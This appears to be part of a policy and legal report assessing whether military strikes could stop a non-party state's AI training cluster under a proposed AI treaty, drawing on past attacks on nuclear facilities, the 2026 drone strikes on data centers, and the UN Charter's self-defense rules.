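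As of late November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed nuclear sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had suggested that diplomacy could prevent another major round of fighting (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, CNN, 2026). But Iran's security chief repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). By November 21 the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators could not rule out renewed escalation (webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

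Bombing has so far greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know much less about what it still has. Nobody outside the country can check the facts that determine whether Iran is now closer to a bomb or further from one. A government that believed Iran was about to build a weapon might reasonably accept the loss of inspections in exchange for the damage. If Iran was only keeping the option open, that loss seems more serious.

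### The wider record

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, looked beyond Osirak to other attacks on nuclear facilities, in wartime and peacetime. They argue that an attack can delay a program directly, by destroying what it needs, or indirectly, by persuading other governments to tighten inspections or stop supplying the target. They find that some attacks caused delays but doubt that the conditions that helped will recur often.

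Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities. In 1943 and 1944, Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers cut off Germany's supply of heavy water, which its scientists wanted for a reactor, though they were far from a bomb anyway. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, with little effect. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactors between 1984 and 1988, and their German builder never returned to complete them. Russia eventually finished one, which began supplying electricity in 2011.

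Bushehr is a good example of bombing's indirect effect. The bombs did a lot of damage, but the plant stayed unfinished for so long mainly because Iran couldn't find another supplier. The bombing is also an odd model for future strikes, because Bushehr was a civilian power plant and is now the one Iranian nuclear site that inspectors still visit.

This kind of comparison is seriously limited because there are few attacks, several took place during larger wars, and each judgment depends on a guess about what the target would otherwise have done. Attackers also choose their targets. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programs or seriously considered it, and finds that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in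 other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. A government that looks dangerous enough to bomb may also be especially determined to rebuild, which would make bombing look less effective than it would be against an average program.

*Attacking the Atom* also appeared long before the 2025 strikes, so it doesn't cover the largest test of bombing an advanced program. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, anticipated part of what happened. It said that attacks can temporarily halt a program, but warned that a state with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts, and that driving a program underground can give the attackers a false sense of security.

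### Comparing the cases

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iraq, 1991–98 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One reactor | One reactor, plus fuel sites that Israel did not hit | More than 20 | At least eight facilities hit in June 2025 |
| Supply | Foreign | Reactor reportedly foreign, fuel made at home | Mostly domestic, with imported parts | Mostly domestic |
| Secrecy before the attack | Open to inspectors | Secret | Mostly secret | Main plants declared |
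| Ability to retaliate | Limited, because Iraq was fighting Iran | Some, but Syria did not use it | Missiles in 1991, little afterward | Strong |
| Inspection afterward | Declared sites only, so inspectors missed the new program | Little until Assad fell | Extensive until 1998 | None at the bombed sites |
| Outcome | A slower but larger secret program | No known rebuilding | Program dismantled | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

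Having a single target helped the attackers at both Osirak and Al-Kibar. Both reactors were foreign-supplied, and neither country replaced its reactor. Iraq restarted its program and Syria did not, because Iraq had the money and scientists to try another method. Inspection mattered most where the attackers had missed a lot, as in Iraq in 1991. With only four cases, it would be unwise to derive a general rule.

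### Would an AI cluster be more like Al-Kibar or Iran?

A large cluster in a small non-party state would at first resemble Al-Kibar. It would probably occupy one campus or a few, depend on foreign chips, and belong to a government with little ability to retaliate. Unlike Al-Kibar, it would probably not be secret, so members would have less trouble finding it. A cluster in a major power would look more like Iran's program, with several sites, some domestic supply and a government able to retaliate.

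Al-Kibar is a weaker guide to how quickly a state could rebuild after a strike. A government can buy chips discreetly, a few hundred at a time, which it can't do with a reactor. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, 100,000 H100s would cost around $3 billion to replace, and the embargo would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. If smugglers could deliver 25,000 a year, replacing the whole cluster would take four years. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the state would need fewer chips as time passed and would match the old cluster's capability after about 14 months. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent of this progress. Slower algorithmic progress or a stricter embargo would lengthen the delay.

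The state would also have good reason to hide the new chips, as Iraq hid its program after 1981. It could spread 100,000 of them over a hundred buildings. Each building would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to detect most sites. Training across so many sites would be slower and would need fast connections between them, and installing the hardware would involve many people who might reveal the sites. Even so, members that bombed a visible cluster might be unable to find the hundred sites that replaced it.

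Chips are also easy to move before an attack. By the weights given earlier, the servers holding 100,000 H100s would weigh about 1,600 tons, or roughly a hundred truckloads. Any sanctions members imposed before a strike would warn the owner. Iran evidently had enough warning in 2025 to take steps to protect its uranium. A data center's power and cooling equipment would be harder to move, and losing it could stop work for months even if every chip survived. The owner could save a trained model more easily than any of the hardware.

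A non-party would be least likely to meet the condition of inspection afterward. Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, and Syria fully opened to them only under a new government. Iran refused to admit inspectors despite a legal duty to do so. A state outside an AI treaty would have no such duty, and MIRI's drafts rule out using a strike to change its government. Members would have to negotiate access with a government they had just bombed, probably by offering chips or sanctions relief. Iran's president similarly said in September 2026 that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

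## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

In 2026, Iran, the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers. Before then, predictions about what a strike on an AI cluster would achieve had to rely on comparisons with nuclear reactors and centrifuges. The strikes interrupted services used by millions of people, and some sites will probably take six months or more to repair. But most of the affected customers recovered their data or resumed work elsewhere, and Yandex, the Russian company with the best-documented losses, says its AI training computers were undamaged.

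### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March, during the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said Amazon supported the American military. According to Amazon, the drones damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment, and at some sites the water used against the fires caused more damage (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

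*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by the legal scholars Moffet and Travers, says that some Emirati banks reported outages and that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. The extent of the damage in Tehran is unclear.

Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, or separate groups of data centers. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones in case one fails. On September 15, six months after the attack, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one particular zone in the Emirates. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Amazon had also lost the data in all its Bahrain zones and was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that copies in a second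 zone are little help when an attack damages several zones in the same region.

Most of Amazon's customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service. Amazon's pace is weak evidence of how fast an owner could rebuild if it had to, because Amazon could serve customers from elsewhere and had little reason to rush new hardware into a war zone.

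### Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte in Russia

Russia began striking data centers in Ukraine in mid-September, which disrupted internet service and television broadcasts. Ukraine had stored critical data in allied European countries, and this limited the harm, according to an Associated Press report, Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). In October Ukraine answered with drone strikes on five Russian sites:

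| Date | Owner and place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, whole site shut down |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir region | Whole site shut down |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | Owner gave few details |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Owner gave few details |

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine, Sberbank is the country's largest bank, and VKontakte is a social network similar to Facebook. The sites held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

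Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the first strike injured nobody. Outages left people unable to order taxis, make payments or check their email. Banks, retailers and news sites that rented Yandex's servers also went down, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Yandex had practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five, but it had not prepared to lose three in four days.

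By November 10, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the other 2.84% is permanently lost and could amount to about 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Most services were running again by then, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, and other experts expected them to take longer.

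The Sasovo site housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. In mid-October, Connor Martin expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and had been moved to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). They were not yet back online (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026).

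Yandex is the only source for the machines' condition, and it had investors to reassure and withdrew its annual revenue forecast the same week. If its account is right, Yandex lost some weeks of AI training but no AI chips to a fire and a complete shutdown at the Sasovo site.

### What carries over to a training cluster

A training cluster has the same physical weaknesses as these sites. It is too big to hide, cannot be moved quickly, and depends on power and cooling equipment that a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can disable. Kaluga is Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)). That much power could run roughly 48,000 H100s. The strikes are therefore evidence about sites nearly as large as the clusters that would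 worry treaty members, although the drones disabled only part of Kaluga.

Stopping work at a site achieves much less than stopping a project. As with sabotage, better algorithms would make up for part of the delay. If a strike delayed the start of a 234-day training run by six months but left the chips intact, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the state would finish only about 12 weeks late. To delay it longer, the attackers would have to destroy the chips or attack repeatedly.

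Yandex moved its supercomputers out less than three weeks after the first strike. But they are small by current standards. When they entered service in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s in total, equivalent to around 1,200 H100s, and they work independently of one another. The owner of a single cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to move about 26 times as many chips and find a new site with enough power to run them.

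A trained model is far easier to save than the data Yandex lost. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, 1/50,000 of the space that data filled. The saved state needed to resume training is several times larger than the model, but still small enough to copy to another city or country. Yandex's customers lost data because they had no backups, and a government that expects an attack is unlikely to make that mistake.

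None of the attackers was trying to stop a dangerous AI project. Iran hit a commercial cloud during a war, and Ukraine retaliated for strikes on its own data centers. The Sberbank strike comes closest to an attack on AI development. The Associated Press calls the site an AI hub, and reports such as CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented the strike as an attack on AI. But nobody has suggested that Sberbank was near building superintelligence. Martin, citing a university close to the Kremlin, puts Russia three to five years behind the leaders.

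The difference in aims makes the evidence hard to apply. A month of outages is a success for an attacker that wants to disrupt daily life, but a treaty member that feared ASI would need a much longer delay. It would probably use heavier weapons and strike again if the first attack failed, so the Russian cases may understate what it could do. They may also overstate it, because Yandex had not designed its data centers to withstand drones, while a government that had refused to join a treaty with a force clause would have had years to prepare.

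### How owners are responding

In March Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to be legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. In April Iran's armed forces made another threat, releasing a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The site's exact location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been public. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

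The Emirates are now reviewing the whole project, six people familiar with it told Reuters (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). The original plan was a single ten-square-mile campus. The first phase will probably still go ahead there with extra protection, while the rest will probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles, and may include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is on track and that it continually reviews the details.

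Spreading data centers across several sites limits the damage from one strike, but it does not hide them. If the Emirates split five gigawatts evenly among ten sites, each would draw 500 megawatts, enough to run nearly 400,000 H100s. That is fifty times the power of the 10-megawatt sites that Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to detect. An attacker that destroyed one site would leave nine-tenths of the capacity in place. It could still find the other nine, but would need a campaign of strikes to destroy them.

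Air defense did little to protect Russia in October. A senior analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too few systems to cover such a large country. A small state with one important cluster could concentrate its defenses there, but it would lose that cluster if they failed once.

Russian companies have been seeking backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. If a non-party placed backup sites for its AI project abroad, treaty members might have to attack a second country to stop the work by force.

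These precautions also make suspicious sites harder to recognize. Before 2026, a data center inside a mountain with missile defenses would have suggested a secret military project. Now its owner may only want to protect it from attacks like those on Amazon's data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, wanted governments to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as an escalation. A Gulf state within range of Iranian drones is unlikely to follow that advice, whatever it is training. Treaty members might therefore face well-protected clusters in countries that never meant to defy them, and the milder kinds of sabotage would be less likely to work there.

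### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs what an attacker may hit once fighting has begun, regardless of who was right to start it. Most governments and lawyers think a single airstrike by one state on another is enough for this law to apply, so it would apply to a treaty member's first strike on a cluster.

Under the laws of war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, counts a building or other object as a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this definition as binding on every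 state.

A data center could qualify as a military objective by its use, if an army ran its command network or chose its targets there, or by its purpose, if the owner had a contract to do such work later. Iran said Amazon's sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities, but Moffet and Travers found no public evidence for this and consider the attacks likely war crimes. They thought too little was known about the data centers in Tehran to judge the attacks there. Their article appeared months before Ukraine's strikes, but the same test applies. Ukraine would need to show that the servers it hit were helping Russian forces, since cutting off taxi apps gives no military advantage.

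Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The usual view is that military use makes an object a military objective even if civilians use it more, and that the attacker must then weigh the harm to civilians. Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They argue that a bomb can't be confined to the military servers in a shared building, so an attack on the building will often be indiscriminate, and they conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. Their argument is strong for a large public cloud with a few military customers, but weaker for a building where most of the servers are military.

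An unregistered AI cluster fits these rules badly. MIRI mainly fears that someone will lose control of an ASI, and an accident in a civilian laboratory would not contribute to military action. Members could argue that a cluster meant to produce ASI is a weapons factory by purpose, because the MIRI draft defines ASI as AI able to destroy humanity. But they would have to show that the cluster was meant to produce ASI. If they could not, bombing a commercial cluster would be unlawful even if its critics believed it might kill everyone, although bombing one that helped an army choose its targets would be lawful.

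The rules for doubtful cases also conflict. The protocol tells attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use, whereas the MIRI drafts presume that unauthorized training beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. The drafts' force clause differs from the protocol in other ways too:

| | Additional Protocol I | Article XII of the MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What members may attack | Military objectives only | AI hardware and facilities that directly enable AI development |
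| What they weigh harm against | The concrete and direct military advantage they expect | The prevention of ASI development |
| Limit on harm to civilians | It must not be excessive, and attackers must take all feasible precautions | Minimize it "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |

The second row matters most. If a member could count the survival of humanity as its military advantage, hardly any number of civilian deaths would be excessive. The words "concrete and direct" are meant to exclude remote or speculative gains, and preventing an ASI that might never have existed is highly speculative. A treaty among the members could not loosen these limits for civilians in a state that had not joined.

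### A cluster that shares its building or its power

Suppose a non-party's cluster is a military objective and fills two of a data center's four halls, while the other two hold hospital records and a national payment system. If the halls are clearly separate, the attackers must not treat the campus as a single target. They must aim at the cluster's halls and expect that fire, water and the loss of shared cooling could ruin equipment in the other two, as happened to some of Amazon's equipment.

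Proportionality then requires attackers to estimate the harm to civilians. Deaths and injuries count, including those among the staff and, on most views, foreseeable ones in hospitals that lose their records. Wrecked civilian servers count as property damage. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object in the legal sense, so on a narrow reading only the hardware that held Yandex's 100,000 lost terabytes would count, not the data itself. Missed payments and canceled court hearings are also hard to include, because the protocol refers to death, injury and damage. Moffet and Travers take a broader view, in which disrupting public services is itself a serious civilian harm.

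The attackers must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to check what the target is and choosing the methods that endanger civilians least. Moffet and Travers cite the Tallinn Manual on cyber law for the view that a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center is unlawful if a more focused one was possible. A member that could disable only the cluster's own servers would therefore struggle to justify bombing the building.

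Attackers must give an effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A day's notice would let the hospitals copy their records and the staff leave. It would also let the owner copy the model and start loading chips onto trucks, so members would probably claim that circumstances did not permit a warning. Whether that claim was justified would depend on how close they thought the project was to success.

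Strikes on shared power supplies would be harder to justify. The MIRI drafts count power supplies as AI hardware, but a substation would legally have to pass the military-objective test separately, and attackers would have to consider everyone else who depended on it. If it also supplied a town's hospital and water pumps, the foreseeable deaths might make the strike unlawful even if nobody was near the explosion. This objection would be much weaker if the cluster had its own power plant.

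The host state must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives apart from civilians, and Moffet and Travers argue that this requires separate data centers for the armed forces. If a state ignores this duty, its enemies still have to respect the civilians inside. A non-party that feared a strike could therefore gain some legal protection by housing its cluster with hospital servers, but this would endanger the patients.

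## Would the UN Charter allow force against a non-party's cluster?

The UN Charter would probably not allow force against a non-party's cluster unless the UN Security Council authorized it. A treaty member could spare every civilian and still act illegally, because the rules on targets are separate from the rules on whether a state may use force at all. The Charter contains the rules on whether a state may use force, and it binds nearly every government, including any that refused to join an AI treaty.

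Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that lawyers widely regard the ban as a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside by agreement. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force to maintain or restore peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs." A government can also consent to foreign force on its territory. Consent would help treaty members if a company was running a dangerous cluster against its government's wishes.

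The Charter's ban on force also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a threat of force is illegal whenever carrying it out would be. MIRI's Article XII is meant to deter non-parties by warning them, so if the strikes are illegal, the warning may be too. However, a general clause in a treaty is less clearly a threat than an ultimatum to a named government, and governments often issue ultimatums without consequences.

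Legal scholars have written very little about using force to prevent ASI. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, observes that most legal work on military AI concerns its use once a war has begun. He examines whether AI can help a government judge if force is justified, not whether a government may bomb someone else's AI. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the law for covering how states start and fight wars but neglecting what they build in peacetime. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, looks to the International Criminal Court for lessons on enforcement.

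Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen come closest, in a chapter summarized in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think some such sabotage could be lawful, but only because it would fall below the level of force. They write that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defense. However, they were considering a technological rival rather than a machine that might kill everyone.

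### Is building ASI an armed attack?

Article XII bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the Charter, so members would need an armed attack to defend against. The ICJ held in 1986 that a use of force counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious enough. A training run fails that test because it isn't a use of force. It may be reckless, but it hurts nobody while it runs as planned.

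If the members feared that the non-party would use its ASI to attack them, the argument would be about how early they may respond to a possible armed attack. MIRI's main fear, that the developer would lose control of the ASI, is harder to fit into Article 51 because nobody would have decided to attack.

Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be deliberate. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at American ships, which suggests that intention matters. Other lawyers look only at scale and effects, so they think a missile launched by accident could be an armed attack. On their view, an escaped ASI that wrecked another country's power grid might count too, if the state that built it was legally responsible for what it did, though by then it could be too late to defend against the ASI.

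Members might also want to strike a private developer whose government was doing nothing to stop it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes a controversial doctrine that lets a victim use force against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. The United States has used this doctrine against terrorists. The doctrine still requires the group to have carried out an armed attack, so it wouldn't cover a company that was only training a model.

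Breaking an agreement is also not an armed attack. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, applies this rule to the Iran war. On July 7, 2026, Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night and declared their ceasefire over. Khachatryan argues that a broken ceasefire permits only responses without force, unless there is also a new armed attack. By the same reasoning, members of an AI treaty could not lawfully bomb a fellow member just for breaking it. They would have even less basis for bombing a non-party, because the treaty does not bind it.

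### The last chance to act

Article 51, read literally, allows self-defense only after an attack has begun. Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, and they usually start from the case of the *Caroline*. British forces destroyed this American steamboat in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." In Roscini's version, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

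A few governments and scholars would let a state act earlier. In 2003 the American scholar Michael Schmitt proposed that a state may strike if its enemy can attack, has irrevocably decided to, and the state is facing its "last possible window of opportunity" to stop the attack. Under this test, it doesn't matter how soon the attack would come.

ASI may be the best argument for such a test. A country that sees an army gathering on its border can usually still fight after the first attack, but an ASI might give no visible warning, and its first attack might disarm or kill its victims. The owner of a finished model could copy it to places that nobody could find, so the last chance for a strike to work might come during training. If the law made governments wait any longer, they could legally defend themselves only once it was too late. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website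 of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines the leaders of the major powers reasoning this way. If they believed their survival depended on nobody building ASI, they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their lives.

This is a good argument about timing, but Schmitt's test also requires an enemy that is able to attack and has decided to:

| Test | What it requires | A state that plans to attack with ASI | A developer that may lose control of ASI |
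|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of Article 51 | An attack has begun | Not met until it attacks | Not met during training |
| *Caroline* | An attack is about to happen and nothing else can stop it | Met, at most, just before the attack | Not met, because nobody plans an attack |
| Last window (Schmitt, 2003) | Ability to attack, a decision to attack, and a last chance to prevent it | Not met until the ASI exists | Not met |
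| Last window (Schmitt, 2025) | As above, but the enemy need only be likely to gain the ability soon | Perhaps met late in training | Not met |

Kevin Jon Heller's *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes how Schmitt loosened the test to deal with Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. In 2022, Schmitt had rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine and insisted that an enemy must already be able to attack. Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2025, so he suggested it might be enough that Iran was likely to acquire one soon and could then hide it underground.

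Heller asks what counts as "soon," how likely the weapon has to be, and how well protected it has to be. An AI version of the test would raise the same questions, and treaty members would have less evidence to answer them with. They would also have to drop the requirement that the target has decided to attack, at least for a developer that only wanted to sell a product. The test would then let a state bomb anything abroad that might one day kill its people by accident, which could include a badly run virus laboratory. Members would also need to lower the standard of certainty, because Schmitt's original test was for an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur," while MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable.

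Any state could invoke such a broad rule. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, Khachatryan warns that preventive force has "no limiting principle," because any powerful state can suspect a neighbor of developing a threatening capability. The United States would have a lot to lose, since it has the largest known AI cluster. Russia could claim that it had one last chance to act whenever an American company announced a bigger training run.

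States can also make the last-chance argument more than once. Israel told the Security Council that its June 2025 attack came in "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States attacked again eight months later. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen counted the claim of another last window among Israel's best legal arguments. A coalition that bombed one cluster could expect to face the same argument for bombing again when the owner bought more chips.

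Heller also finds that at most four governments (Australia, Britain, Israel and the United States) have claimed a right to act in the last window, while the 120-member Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly insisted on the narrow reading of Article 51. The Movement's joint statements may hide differences between its members, but four governments are far too few to change a rule that binds all states.

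### Necessity and proportionality

Even a state facing an armed attack may use only the force needed to stop that attack. According to a Just Security reply to the US State Department's defense of the February 2026 Iran strikes, peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, must be unavailable or exhausted. That standard was difficult to meet because the strikes came two days after talks that both sides had agreed to continue.

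Treaty members would have a similar problem if they had watched a cluster go up for a year without offering its owner anything. In the last week of training, they might have no alternative to a strike, but only because they had tried nothing else in the previous 51 weeks. Offering inspections or computing time in members' data centers would strengthen their legal case as well as their diplomacy. Article XII lets members skip the milder measures when time is short, even if they could have started earlier.

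Under the law of self-defense, whether force is proportionate depends on what the defender needs to stop the attack. If an ASI were about to attack, destroying the cluster that ran it would probably be proportionate. Destroying every chip factory in the country would be harder to defend, unless the owner could otherwise quickly rebuild the cluster.

Article 51 also requires a state to report its self-defense to the Security Council immediately. A member that had secretly destroyed a cluster might never want to report it, but the ICJ has said that a missing report can suggest that a state didn't believe it was acting in self-defense.

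### How governments have reacted to preventive strikes

Governments can change the law on self-defense through what they do and what they accept as lawful. Their reactions to earlier strikes are therefore evidence of what the law is, and of how they might respond to an attack on a cluster.

| Attack | Legal argument given in public | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel claimed self-defense against a future nuclear attack | The Security Council unanimously condemned it |
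| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None, because Israel did not acknowledge the attack | Few governments protested, and the Council passed no resolution |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States and Britain relied on earlier Council resolutions | Many governments called the invasion illegal |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel claimed a last chance to act, and the United States said it was defending Israel | At the Council's meeting on the American strikes, only Israel clearly supported them |
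| Iran, February 2026 | The United States claimed self-defense in a continuing conflict | Governments split, though most lawyers called the attack illegal |

Resolution 487, on Osirak, is the clearest of these reactions. It called Israel's raid a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for it, but the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open the possibility that a later strike would have been lawful. Iraq had also admitted inspectors to its reactor, and a non-party that refused all inspection of its cluster would get less sympathy.

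Israel offered no legal argument for its strike on Al-Kibar, so other governments' silence does not mean they accepted one. It shows only that a government can sometimes carry out a preventive strike without consequences.

The United States announced in 2002 that it would act against threats before they were fully formed. But when it invaded Iraq the next year, its formal letter to the Council relied mainly on resolutions from the 1990s, not on a right of preventive self-defense. In 2004 a UN panel on security threats accepted that a state may respond to an imminent attack but rejected preventive force without the Council's approval: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said a government with good evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Council.

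The reactions to the attack on Iran in February 2026 were more forgiving. Within hours, Canada and Australia supported the United States. Britain, France and Germany said only that they had not taken part and were committed to regional stability (Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) collects the statements). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the attack under international law would have little effect. Spain and Italy called it illegal, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

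The case for a new rule is weak even here, because most supporters approved of the aim without saying that the attack was lawful. The attackers didn't defend a general right to preventive war either. The State Department's legal statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, relies on a conflict with Iran that was already under way, including attacks by Iran-backed armed groups. Treaty members could not make that argument if they bombed a data center in a country that had never attacked anyone.

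Some lawyers think their colleagues are too sure of themselves. Another Just Security article quotes the American scholar Julian Ku, who complains that the law treats every strike as either lawful or unlawful, with little room to distinguish very different cases. A single strike on an empty data center, after years of refused offers, would be easier to excuse than a war to overthrow a government. But a more lenient judgment afterward wouldn't give treaty members a right to attack, and they couldn't count on it beforehand.

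### Why a treaty cannot create the right

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't impose duties on a state without its consent, so MIRI's agreement wouldn't change a non-party's obligations. The Convention also makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over its members' other agreements. If the Charter forbids a strike, UN members can't make it lawful by signing a treaty that permits it.

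In Article XII, members agree not to treat a Protective Action as "an act of aggression or justification for the use of force," but this promise can't bind the country they have bombed or any other non-party. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the bombardment of another state's territory, though it lets the Security Council decide otherwise in light of the circumstances. If a strike counted as an armed attack under the Charter, the victim could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

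Members that helped with an illegal strike could be breaking the law themselves. According to the blog Völkerrechtsblog, a state is complicit if it knowingly assists another state's illegal act. A cautious government could keep its Article I promise to "assist, or not impede" by doing nothing. But if it supplied intelligence or opened its airspace for the strike, it would share responsibility.

A state that joined the treaty and later left is a slightly different case, because it once agreed to Article XII. Governments have occasionally consented to intervention in advance. For example, the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers dispute whether advance consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention. A state that had formally withdrawn from the treaty would have a strong argument that it no longer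 consented.

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the Charter as an example of international law already recognizing protective action. Chapter VII allows force against threats to peace, but it gives that power to the Security Council, not to any government that feels threatened. They also cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 airstrikes, but the fact that states took these actions does not show that they had a right to.

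The best legal argument for Article XII depends on how many states joined. If nearly every government ratified it and then accepted strikes under it as lawful, lawyers could argue that the general law of self-defense had changed. Even a peremptory norm can be replaced by a new one that the international community as a whole accepts. Such acceptance would take much more than an agreement between the United States and China, and the non-parties' objections would count against it.

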